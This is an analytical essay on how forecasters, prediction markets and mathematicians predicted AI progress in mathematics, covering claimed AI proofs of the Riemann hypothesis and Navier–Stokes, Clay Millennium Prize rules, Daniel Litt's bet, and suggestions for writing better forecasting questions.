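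Manifold's question about P versus NP handles joint work better. A proof by a human researcher with AI help counts if the AI came up with a key part of it, but not if the AI only checked the researcher's idea. The creator admits that this distinction is fuzzy. Under this rule, the Riemann proof would count as a "yes" because of Claude's suggestion about theta lifts.

Another market, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, listed human–AI collaboration as a separate answer. At different times, traders gave a joint proof an 8% and a 20% chance, compared with 3% for AI alone and at most 3% for people alone. They picked the right kind of solver, but they always gave "no proof" at least a 75% chance, and only about 20 people traded. The market still can't resolve to collaboration because it requires a prestigious journal to publish the proof after peer review.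 On November 27, EconoTimes' *K33* (2026) still described the proof as a draft under academic review.

A journal has no obvious way to referee 17 million lines of Lean. Its referees could accept the machine check and review a shorter account of the ideas, but someone has to write that account first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly, and probably very soon. Traders in the market are now in effect betting on whether Aaronson or Alpöge is right about the timing.

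Some criteria could not work as written. The Manifold question about the year of the first AI solution accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or "an officially accepted Clay Institute submission", but Clay takes no submissions. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* had a deadline of the end of 2025 and relied on Clay to judge the proof's validity, which would have taken at least two years. One trader also noticed that the AI was allowed to use the internet. If a person proved the hypothesis first, an AI could copy out the proof and perhaps count as its author.

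### The prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) sets three conditions before Clay will consider a solution: it must appear in a suitable refereed publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. To judge acceptance, Clay may look at how many independent articles, conferences and awards the work has inspired. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't replace any of these conditions, although Clay can relax its publication standards if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct.

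Traders seem to have overlooked the two-year wait between a solution's publication and a Millennium Prize. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* reproduces June 2026 prices from a Kalshi market that pays out only when Clay announces an award. The prices implied a 3% chance of an award before 2027, 13% before 2028 and 33% before 2029. No credible solution was in print by the end of 2025, the deadline for an award before 2028, so the first two contracts could pay out only if Clay changed its rules. For the third to pay out, a journal would have to publish a solution within about six months of those prices. Perelman's case suggests an even longer wait, since Clay announced his prize in 2010, seven years after his proof.

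The market's terms also exclude counterexamples and disproofs unless a contract specifically includes them. Clay accepts either a proof or a disproof of smoothness as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a trader could argue that OpenAI disproved smoothness, so an award for it shouldn't count.

Clay's rules do not mention AI. They allow an award to one or several solvers, so Alpöge could receive the money for Riemann. Navier–Stokes has no obvious recipient, because thousands of agents did most of the work. Clay gives special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and can include the people who had them. That could help Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but it would not cover Buckmaster's complaint, which concerns unpublished work. If Clay can't decide who deserves credit, it may give no prize. Its deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years.

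### How many famous problems fell

Single problems can mislead, because a company may happen to pick one that suits its model. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Even a forecast that assumed this record rate would have predicted only two in those six months, too low by a factor of 16.

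Mentions in papers measure fame better than difficulty, but one advantage of the ranking is that AI companies didn't choose it. It can also be used to test whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21%, among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release.

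These counts don't show how often AI fails. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. By the company's own account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected for interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four models solved none.

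An AI with a low success rate on each problem can still produce many results if it attempts enough problems. If it has a 6% chance on each of 100 independent problems, it will almost certainly solve at least one. With six problems, the chance is 31%. Forecasters who judged the Millennium problems one at a time could easily miss this. The companies also put far more computing into the famous problems. A typical result in the October release took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, and OpenAI's agents used at least 6,500 times as many on Navier–Stokes.

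## What did mathematicians predict about AI doing their research?

Some mathematicians made forecasts about research as a whole, as well as about single problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. The best documented is a bet made in March 2025 by Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto. He gave three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. He conceded in August 2026, although he thought no AI had yet met the condition.

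### The bet

Litt had posted a thread on March 9 mocking the idea that AI would soon do everything better than people, including smelling flowers. Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, proposed the bet in the discussion that followed. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, an interview with Litt, gives the stakes as $250 from Besiroglu against $750 from Litt. If the chance of AI succeeding is p, Besiroglu's expected profit in dollars is

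> 750p − 250(1 − p) = 1000p − 250,

which is zero when p is 25%. The bet therefore made sense for Besiroglu only if he put the chance above 25%, and for Litt only if he put it below. Litt's own figure may have been much lower. He thought AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by then, but "quite unlikely that it will be able to produce one on its own". A forecast of 25% would score −2 bits, and anything lower would score worse.

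Litt was a skeptic only by the AI industry's standards. He guessed in the same conversation that AI would do high-quality research within a couple of decades, while the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 didn't expect AI to prove theorems fit for top journals until 2045.

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) set out the terms on Manifold. The best models of March 2030 would have to do new research without detailed mathematical guidance, using at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge. He later explained that the budget was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper.

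A trader asked whether one paper would be enough. Besiroglu replied with ChatGPT's reading of the terms. Litt wrote that the AI would have to be able to produce such papers repeatedly, because the bet was a proxy for whether the best models have an "absolute advantage over top mathematicians in doing math research," but that a single autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough. He wasn't sure how to rule if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, and said he would lean toward Besiroglu in an unclear case.

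The probability on Manifold was 56% in December 2025 and 63% in April 2026. One doubter put the chance in single digits because public models kept making serious mistakes on any nonstandard question. Another didn't trust the companies because they had several hundred billion dollars at stake, which gave them an incentive to hide human guidance.

### Why Litt conceded early

Litt still saw large obstacles after the olympiad gold medals of July 2025. He asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that good research takes months or years, unlike an olympiad problem. He suspected that AI was held back by trouble with long context, long-term planning and consistency, and by unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He added that developers might solve some of these problems soon, or might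 already have done so.

By February 2026 Daniel Litt expected to lose his bet, according to an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Early that year, several mathematicians gave AI companies ten problems they had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. An OpenAI model appeared to solve five and a Google DeepMind agent six, which Litt said was better than he had expected. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said he would have recommended the paper without hesitation if a human had submitted it to the *Annals*. But the problem is in discrete geometry, and Litt's bet was about number theory.

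On August 1 OpenAI announced its ten results on long-standing problems. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, understood the company to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution, while the bet allowed $100,000. He noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. One Manifold trader thought the limit should cover failures too. Even then, at $2,000 an attempt, one success in 50 attempts would be enough to meet it.

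Litt conceded within days. He told Be Giant that he had got two things wrong. He had expected models to do mathematics more like humans, so that a model that could write one *Annals* paper could write any *Annals* paper. Instead they did high-quality work in "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do." He had also expected slower progress. In 2025 the models knew far more than any person, and a human with that knowledge would almost certainly have done very good mathematics. He concluded that the models lacked some other abilities. They acquired some of these faster than he expected and didn't need others, because they could use their knowledge and other superhuman strengths instead.

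This was close to the unclear case that Litt had described in 2025, and he conceded, as he had said he would. Later results make his concession look less generous. In October OpenAI released its proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions an AI proof that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the critical line. Before 2026 nobody had improved on the easy bound of 1/2. The new result is number theory of *Annals* quality by any reasonable judgment, so if the models worked without mathematical guidance, AI met the condition, or came very close, more than three years before the deadline.

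The narrowness Litt described also weakens one trader's earlier argument that a "yes" would mean AI was rapidly improving itself by 2030. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each an AI could match its output for $4 million and produce a hundred times as much for $400 million, which the trader thought would be worth more than all human mathematical research in a year. The argument works only if a model that can write some *Annals* papers can write as many as anyone will pay for, on any subject.

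### Tao, Gowers and Buzzard

In his June 2023 essay *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, Terence Tao wrote that he expected "2026-level AI" to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research", provided that people used it properly and combined it with tools such as proof checkers, internet search and symbolic algebra software.

Tao got the date right and chose his conditions well. The best results of 2026 were trustworthy largely because Lean had checked them. If anything, he was too cautious in predicting that AI would be a co-author, since a co-author still works with someone. He also asked how journals and graduate schools would cope once AI could help students produce entry-level papers in less than a day. In May 2026, Gowers judged that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had taken under two hours to find a result that would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted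 in Logic Matters, *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026).

Gowers had been making longer-range predictions since 1999, when he described three stages. In the first, already under way, computers did boring calculations for mathematicians. In the second, which he expected soon, computers with databases of concepts and proof methods would become very helpful at proving theorems without threatening anyone's job. In the third, within a century, they would be better at it than people. The second stage took about 25 years, longer than "soon" suggests, and the databases played little part in it. His estimate of a century for the third stage was probably much too long. Gowers (2017) had already shortened it in *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, predicting that computers would probably surpass humans at finding proofs "within a small number of decades."

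Nine years after that talk, Gowers described one of OpenAI's ten results, on Ramsey numbers, as something he "didn't necessarily expect to see solved in my lifetime". He had worked on the problem himself. The problem is to find how large a group of points can be, if every pair is joined by a line in one of k colors, before some triangle must have all its sides the same color. OpenAI's model proved that this size grows faster than exponentially in k.

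Kevin Buzzard's predictions from 2023 are harder to grade. In the abstract for a talk that March, he asked whether in ten years people would be able to type in the Riemann hypothesis, press a button and get a correct proof. "My guess is no," he wrote. A proof came in under four years, but Alpöge had guided Claude, so nobody has yet shown that AI can produce one without human guidance. Buzzard also thought it "not out of the question" that machines would give people mathematical ideas within ten years. Claude's suggestion about theta lifts is a clear example.

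In the slides for the talk, *Will computers prove theorems?*, Buzzard (2023) was blunter about the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. He called an AI proof "complete science fiction", partly because even stating the conjecture requires the theory that Wiles and Taylor developed for Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude formalized a large part of that theory in August 2026, but no AI proof of the conjecture is known.

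By November 2026, some experts had stopped predicting dates. The night before Alpöge's announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that people shouldn't be sure of such things anymore.

### How narrow is AI's range?

In May 2026 Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, took up the question in August. He noticed that nearly all the most famous AI results up to then were counterexamples, and The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* made this its headline. Gowers himself doubted that counterexamples were the right category. Compare two theorems:

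- There is an N such that for every odd n above N there are three primes that add up to n (Vinogradov).
- There is a c > 0 such that for every n there are two n-dimensional normed spaces whose distance from each other, on a standard measure, is at least cn (Gluskin).

Vinogradov's and Gluskin's results both have the form "there is, for every, there are", yet mathematicians regard Vinogradov's as a theorem and Gluskin's as the discovery of an example. The label depends on what people found difficult and what they had expected to be true. This is a reason to be cautious about any count of AI counterexamples, including the later count in which they were no more common among AI results than among human ones.

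Gowers suggested a different explanation. Language models have broad knowledge and work fast, so they do well on problems where one can try many fairly ordinary ideas until one works. Experts who studied the solutions were often amazed at first, then found that the approach wasn't very novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. People have the advantage when there are too many possibilities to search and one needs a "nose" for which are promising. Gowers often received replies in which ChatGPT 5.6 Pro claimed to have reduced his problem to a narrower one. These seemed encouraging at first, but less so after five of them had led to no progress.

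Gowers's 2017 talk was about how people keep their searches small, with the aim of teaching computers to do the same. The models of 2026 solved major problems without having fully learned this, and Litt likewise wrote that they could do without some human skills. Gowers said he would be convinced that AI had the remaining skills by a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which far surpassed the previous bounds by a method unlike anything he had thought of trying. He expected AI to produce such a proof, probably quite soon.

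The Riemann proof, which came three months later, may or may not pass Gowers's test. In a post reproduced by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people could previously suspect AI of solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that they had named this one in advance for decades. That greatly weakens the idea that AI can solve only conveniently selected problems. But Alpöge chose the direction, so some of the "nose" was human. Gowers also wanted methods that seem beautiful and natural in hindsight, and nobody can judge that while the full argument exists only in Lean.

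### With or without help

Litt's distinction between AI taking part in a paper and AI producing one alone mattered a great deal in 2025, but it has since become less useful for predicting how good the mathematics will be. People contributed far more to the Riemann proof than to the Navier–Stokes proof, yet both results are far above the level of a typical *Annals* paper.

AI developers and mathematicians also tend to mean different things by autonomy. Besiroglu's terms ruled out detailed guidance from people during the work, while Gowers was also thinking of help from the literature. When a model produces an idea that seems to need deep thought, an observer can't tell whether the model worked it out or adapted a published argument. Gowers suggested giving carefully designed problems to weaker models that had been partly shielded from the mathematical literature. The strongest models are hard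 to test this way, because much of their ability comes from the breadth of their training data.

### Solving problems and understanding them

AI companies usually announced their achievements as solved problems, and the bet was likewise about finished papers, but many mathematicians think research includes more than this. In an interview, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), Litt argued that solving problems is only one part of mathematics, and that models still struggled with intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions. He had conceded the bet to Besiroglu a month earlier, so he was not redefining research to avoid losing.

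In August, Tao was concerned about what happens after a proof. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports his view that mathematicians used to rely on results alone to show the value of their work, which was enough until people found a way to "automate outcomes without process." A result becomes most useful when it reaches the textbooks, because engineers and physicists read those and not the latest papers in the *Annals*. Before that, someone has to explain it and fit it into the rest of the subject. Litt asked who would read OpenAI's ten solutions, and answered that only academic mathematicians could.

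Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, wrote in August that language models helped him mainly with coding and searching the literature, which had never taken up much of his time. He thought they began in 2026 to improve his understanding of mathematics on balance, but only slightly.

Unclear rewards may be the hardest to remove of the obstacles Litt listed in 2025. Lean can check whether a model's proof is correct during training, but no program can check whether a definition is fruitful or a question is worth asking. Gowers pointed out that models can't learn this from published proofs either, because those proofs leave out the false starts. He suggested rewarding models for reaching a solution with fewer dead ends, which might make them better at judging which approaches to try but would not teach them which problems to choose.

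## Were the forecasts systematically too slow, and why?

Forecasters tended to expect AI's progress in mathematics later than it came, but the famous misses exaggerate the problem because a few jumps in ability settled most of the questions. Until 2026, forecasts for a year or less ahead were mostly good. The large errors came from forecasts made several years ahead and from most forecasts of when AI would do research.

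### The record in one table

The table lists the main forecasts by date, and two of them need explaining. In July 2025, 41 traders in Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* put a 41% chance on a model passing that mark in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, predicted that AI would probably solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad. *Hurtling through 2026* checks this and several of Cotra's other predictions at mid-year. Cotra expected about four in five of them to come true.

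Scores in bits are logarithmic, so an answer of 50% earns −1.

| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Within ten years | 1996 at the earliest | Too fast by at least 29 years |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2016 | AI matches the best Putnam contestants | 50% by 2050 | December 2025 | Too slow by 24 years |
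| Szegedy | 2019 | Superhuman mathematician | Within a decade | 2026, for solving problems | About right |
| Hypermind forecasters | August 2021 | Best MATH score in June 2025 | About 52% | 50.3% by June 2022 | Too slow by about three years |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% | July 2025 | Too slow, −2.6 bits |
| Christiano | February 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | July 2025 | Too slow, −3.6 bits |
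| Superforecasters | 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | July 2025 | Too slow, −5.4 bits |
| AI experts | 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | July 2025 | Too slow, −3.5 bits |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2022 | AI matches the best Putnam contestants | 50% by 2027 | December 2025 | About right |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | Best MATH score in June 2023 | Slightly above 70% | 69.6% | About right |
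| Tao | June 2023 | AI is a trustworthy co-author | 2026 | 2026 | About right |
| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Litt | March 2025 | AI alone writes *Annals*-quality papers by 2030 | Below 25% | Conceded in August 2026 | Too slow |
| Traders on the wager | July 2025 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | About 40% | Days later | Near even odds, −1.3 bits |
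| Manifold traders | July 2025 | FrontierMath score reaches 80% | 2026 the likeliest year | 2026 | About right |
| Todd | August 2025 | Best FrontierMath score in 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
| Expert panel | Autumn 2025 | AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% | September 2026 | Too slow about ability |
| Metaculus members | November 2025 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median of 2059 | November 2026 | Too slow by 33 years |
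| Cotra | Before the 2026 olympiad | AI solves its hardest problem | Probably | July 2026 | About right |
| Buzzard | April 2026 | Full formal proof of Fermat by 2029 | Saw no path to it | August 2026 | Too slow |

Eleven of the 20 forecasts were too slow, seven were about right and one was too fast. The remaining one, the traders' 40%, is hard to classify.

### How many separate misses?

If forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction, at least 11 of the 12 clear misses would be too slow only about 0.3% of the time. But this calculation treats the misses as independent. Four concern the same gold medal, and the Putnam result came five months later in the same wave of progress. Another five depend on the 2026 surge in AI research. Grouping the related misses leaves roughly three surprises that came sooner than forecast, in 2022, 2025 and 2026, and Simon and Newell's error in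 the other direction. With equal chances of either error, at least three of these four would be too slow 5 times in 16.

The answer also depends on which forecasts are counted. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists forecasts that have been falsified or are still open. Its entries from before 1990, starting with Simon and Newell's chess prediction, all predicted AI advances too early. A reader of that archive would conclude that forecasters are too optimistic, while a reader of Todd's scorecard would conclude the opposite. A list such as *2025 in AI predictions* is a fairer sample because it collects dated predictions while many are still undecided.

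Bets have their own bias because each one needs someone who doubts the milestone, so every success leaves a loser on the record. People who agreed that gold was likely had nothing to bet about, and few now recall what they thought. In the comments on Christiano's terms in 2022, one reader guessed that most people working in deep learning would go above Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano thought most academics in AI would side with him, but nobody polled either group at the time.

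Assessments of forecasts beyond mathematics also differ on whether forecasters were too slow. Alexander checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones in 2023 and judged it "just right" overall. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, concluded that the language models of 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both can be right, because the survey also covered robots and games. Forecasts for mathematics were too slow, like those for language, probably because language models drove most of the progress in mathematics.

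Forecasts for a single year look much more accurate. According to Epoch AI, the AI Digest survey's 421 respondents were close on most of its five benchmarks. Their median was slightly low on FrontierMath and on a test of machine-learning research. It was clearly low on cybersecurity (62%, against an actual 82%) and computer use (60% against 72.6%), and too high on software repair (88% against 80.9%). Respondents had some help on FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was still open.

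People who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 did no better in that survey than people who expected it later. So general optimism about AI was not enough to forecast benchmarks well.

After these corrections, there is still good evidence that people underestimated progress over several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 tournament, experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results on four AI questions, and superforecasters assigned 9.7%. If these are the probabilities of at least that much progress, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many unrelated questions. Four related questions are weak evidence on their own, but later long-range forecasts missed in the same direction after everyone had seen the earlier surprises.

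### Overrating difficulty in one's own field

Christiano's first reaction in 2021 was that gold by 2025 was out of reach. Shortly before he lost the wager, he called that reaction "a classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain". He also blamed adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had picked the claim he most disagreed with.

But he had mostly corrected the mistake within the same week by checking old exams. He didn't regard it as an error about AI, because no AI news was involved. He thought that the bias, along with a wish to stay consistent, still held his final forecast of 8% down a little. The main reason he gave was that public progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected.

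That fits his forecast, since an 8% chance of gold means that gold required progress at about his 92nd percentile or faster. A well-calibrated forecaster will see a result that extreme about once in 12 tries, so the loss alone doesn't show that Christiano was biased. It doesn't show that he was well calibrated either, because someone whose range of outcomes is too narrow will also repeatedly see results near its edge.

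Other mathematicians' forecasts give mixed support to the idea that experts in a task overestimate its difficulty. Buzzard's and Litt's forecasts were too slow, but Tao's was about right. The AI experts beat the superforecasters in the tournament, although their expertise was in AI, not olympiad problems. Christiano's remedy, studying real exams before forecasting, doubled his forecast.

### Trends that were missing or ignored

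Theorem proving had lacked a trend in 2021, but it had one by 2025, and *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that it pointed to a gold medal. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to a given level. The argument runs as follows:

1. At an 80% success rate, o3 managed tasks of 20 minutes.
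2. The model had been public for three months, and laboratories are perhaps six months ahead of what they release. That makes nine months of progress.
3. If the length doubles every three months in mathematics, it reaches 160 minutes.
4. Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem.

The conclusion depends heavily on the doubling time. If it is four months instead of three, the length is 95 minutes, which is barely enough. If it is six months, the length is 57 minutes, and the method predicts failure. Even a model with an 80% chance of solving each of six problems would solve five or more only about 66% of the time, so this trend would have justified roughly the odds of late May 2025, when Manifold had the bet at 69%.

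Commenters objected that the post explained a result everyone already knew. One calculated from a Google model's 50% score on the USA's national olympiad in May that AI would need about six more months, when the contest was two months away. The post's author replied that they had also predicted the gold medal in advance. When challenged to forecast an unresolved question, the author suggested a score above 80% on the computer-use benchmark by the end of 2025, depending on when companies released models. The result was 72.6%, so the forecast was too high, though closer than the 60% that the AI Digest's respondents had predicted with much older data.

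Many forecasters had past trends to extrapolate from but didn't use them. Epoch AI read respondents' explanations for their low cybersecurity forecasts and found that some said the benchmark was hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Todd did look at trends, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one.

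Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Because scores can't exceed 100%, it is convenient to track proportional growth in the odds instead. FrontierMath's best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by 34. Another 34-fold increase would give 96% at the end of 2026. But starting from o3's 24%, the odds only slightly more than doubled, and repeating that increase would give 60%. The actual score was 94% by September. Extending the trend therefore helps, but a single new model can greatly change the estimated trend.

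### What the laboratories knew

Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote after the gold medal that people at a leading laboratory usually know "where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else" (quoted by Willison). Outsiders have to guess, and the traders who sold before the 2025 olympiad may have mistaken a lack of announcements for a lack of progress.

However, secrecy explains only errors of months, and many forecasts were off by years or decades. It can't account for a forecast of 2059 made in November 2025. Brown also said that the gold medal had surprised many people inside OpenAI, so a well-placed insider might have done no better than the traders.

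Forecasters discounted some inside information that was public. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating, decided to take him fairly seriously, and gave a 40% chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the institute's panel gave about 20%. Mayland suspected that some of them had never seen the remark. Hassabis was only a few months off, although OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, solved a problem.

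Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also forecast fast progress in mathematics in July 2025. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Executives have reasons to exaggerate, so distrusting them was reasonable, but on this subject it made forecasters less accurate.

### Old entries

When AI progress speeds up, Metaculus forecasts that haven't been updated are usually too slow. But an old forecast reflects an earlier view, which can be more accurate than the current one. Between late May and early June 2025, the price of the wager fell from 69% to 58%. The price for gold in 2025 on a Manifold market with 14 traders stayed at 77%, probably because nobody was paying attention to it, and turned out to be the better forecast.

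Recent forecasts were also too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when AI could do 90-minute software tasks with 80% success. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave median forecasts of between three and four hours for the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added results for a preview of a new Anthropic model that had already reached about that level.

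The same survey suggests that superforecasters have learned from their earlier misses. In 2022 they forecast slower progress than the experts did, but in this survey their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' and nine years earlier than the public's.

### Strict terms that look like doubts about AI

Some forecasts seem too slow only because readers overlook their conditions. In early July 2025, Metaculus showed three quite different timetables for the same ability. The median date for gold at the International Math Olympiad was January 10, 2026 for a publicly available language model and June 21, 2026 for an open-source AI. On the AIMO grand prize question, *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), members gave a 36% chance to 2028 or later. The forecast for a publicly available model was good, if DeepSeekMath-V2's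 result of November 2025 counts.

Mayland's answers show the effect within one person's forecast. He gave AI a 2% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 and a 40% chance by 2030. He understood "solved" to mean that Clay had recognized the solution, so the 2% reflected Clay's two-year wait rather than deep skepticism about AI.

The expert panel's 10% for 2027 was much too low as a forecast of what AI could do. But if the question follows Clay's rules, it will almost certainly resolve no, which makes 10% too high. Scoring forecasts by the official resolution would therefore reward the people who expected least from AI, along with those who had read the rules.

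Strict terms can't excuse the olympiad forecasts of 2022. Christiano's terms were fairly loose, and he still gave 8%.

### The belief that AI needs every human skill

The forecasts by Litt and Todd in effect assumed that AI would need all of a mathematician's abilities before it could do good research. That September, *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026) discussed models that were solving open problems without all of those abilities.

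Mayland tried to guard against this mistake by keeping in mind Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. He reasoned that a system with enormous computing power might solve problems that seem extremely hard to a person. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, who expected the Putnam to take AI longer than folding laundry, seem to have overlooked this.

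This explanation works best for research. It explains little about the MATH benchmark forecasts, because forecasters in 2021 knew that a model only had to produce a correct final answer and still expected the result achieved in 2022 to take until 2025. It also doesn't account for the dates forecasters chose, since someone who understood that AI could do without intuition might still have expected the Riemann proof in 2035.

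Of the six explanations, neglecting or misreading trends probably accounts for most of the error on benchmarks, and believing that AI would need a full set of human skills probably accounts for most of the error on research. Neither is needed to explain why Christiano lost, because progress was fast and a sensible forecaster in 2021 could have considered that unlikely.

### Writing better questions

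Question writers should separate ability from every other condition, not only from openness. Suppose a platform wants to know about P versus NP. It could ask:

- Will a proof assistant have accepted a proof or disproof by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035, for a formal statement that three named experts consider faithful?
- If so, will AI have supplied a key idea, in the judgment of the same experts?
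- If so, will it have worked without mathematical guidance from people?
- By what date will Clay have recognized the solution?

A forecaster might answer 30%, 80% and 50% to the first three questions for 2030. If asked only a single question about an AI that works alone, the same forecaster would answer with the product, 12%, and readers would take that for a low opinion of AI.

Breaking up a question may also make the answer more accurate. Bosse and colleagues had language models research smaller subquestions before forecasting, and the average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is small and may not carry over to people making predictions about mathematics, because the experiment tested AI forecasters on current affairs.

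Forecasts of a benchmark score are more useful when they cover several thresholds instead of one. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved no, as it would have whether the best score was 3% or 84%. Questions at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% would have shown that AI reached the lowest mark in 2025 and the others within nine months of 2026. A forecaster's answers to them would also show whether they expected a slow climb or a jump.

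Question writers should show a trend baseline next to the question, with the date of the data and more than one starting point. The AI Digest survey told respondents that AI companies' combined revenue was $4.7 billion, a figure based partly on four-month-old data, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, while the actual result was $30.4 billion, so fixing the baseline would have removed only part of the error.

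Platforms should also date individual entries and publish the median of those made in the last month or two beside the median of all entries. Readers could then see whether anyone still believed a forecast of 2059.

The answer format is worth testing before a question opens, because it can affect the forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025) cites a survey in which people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million. Mathematics milestones rarely involve such small chances, but the superforecasters' 2.3% for olympiad gold came from a question that asked for a year. Asking half of the participants for a year and half for a probability would show how much the format affects the answer.

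The writer should also get someone's agreement to rule on the outcome, then name that person and a substitute. Otherwise traders could be left depending on an inactive committee, as they were in the real-money olympiad market.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. Forecasters would get quick feedback and could correct a tendency to underestimate the pace of progress before it had lasted a decade. These tournaments may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, however. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.
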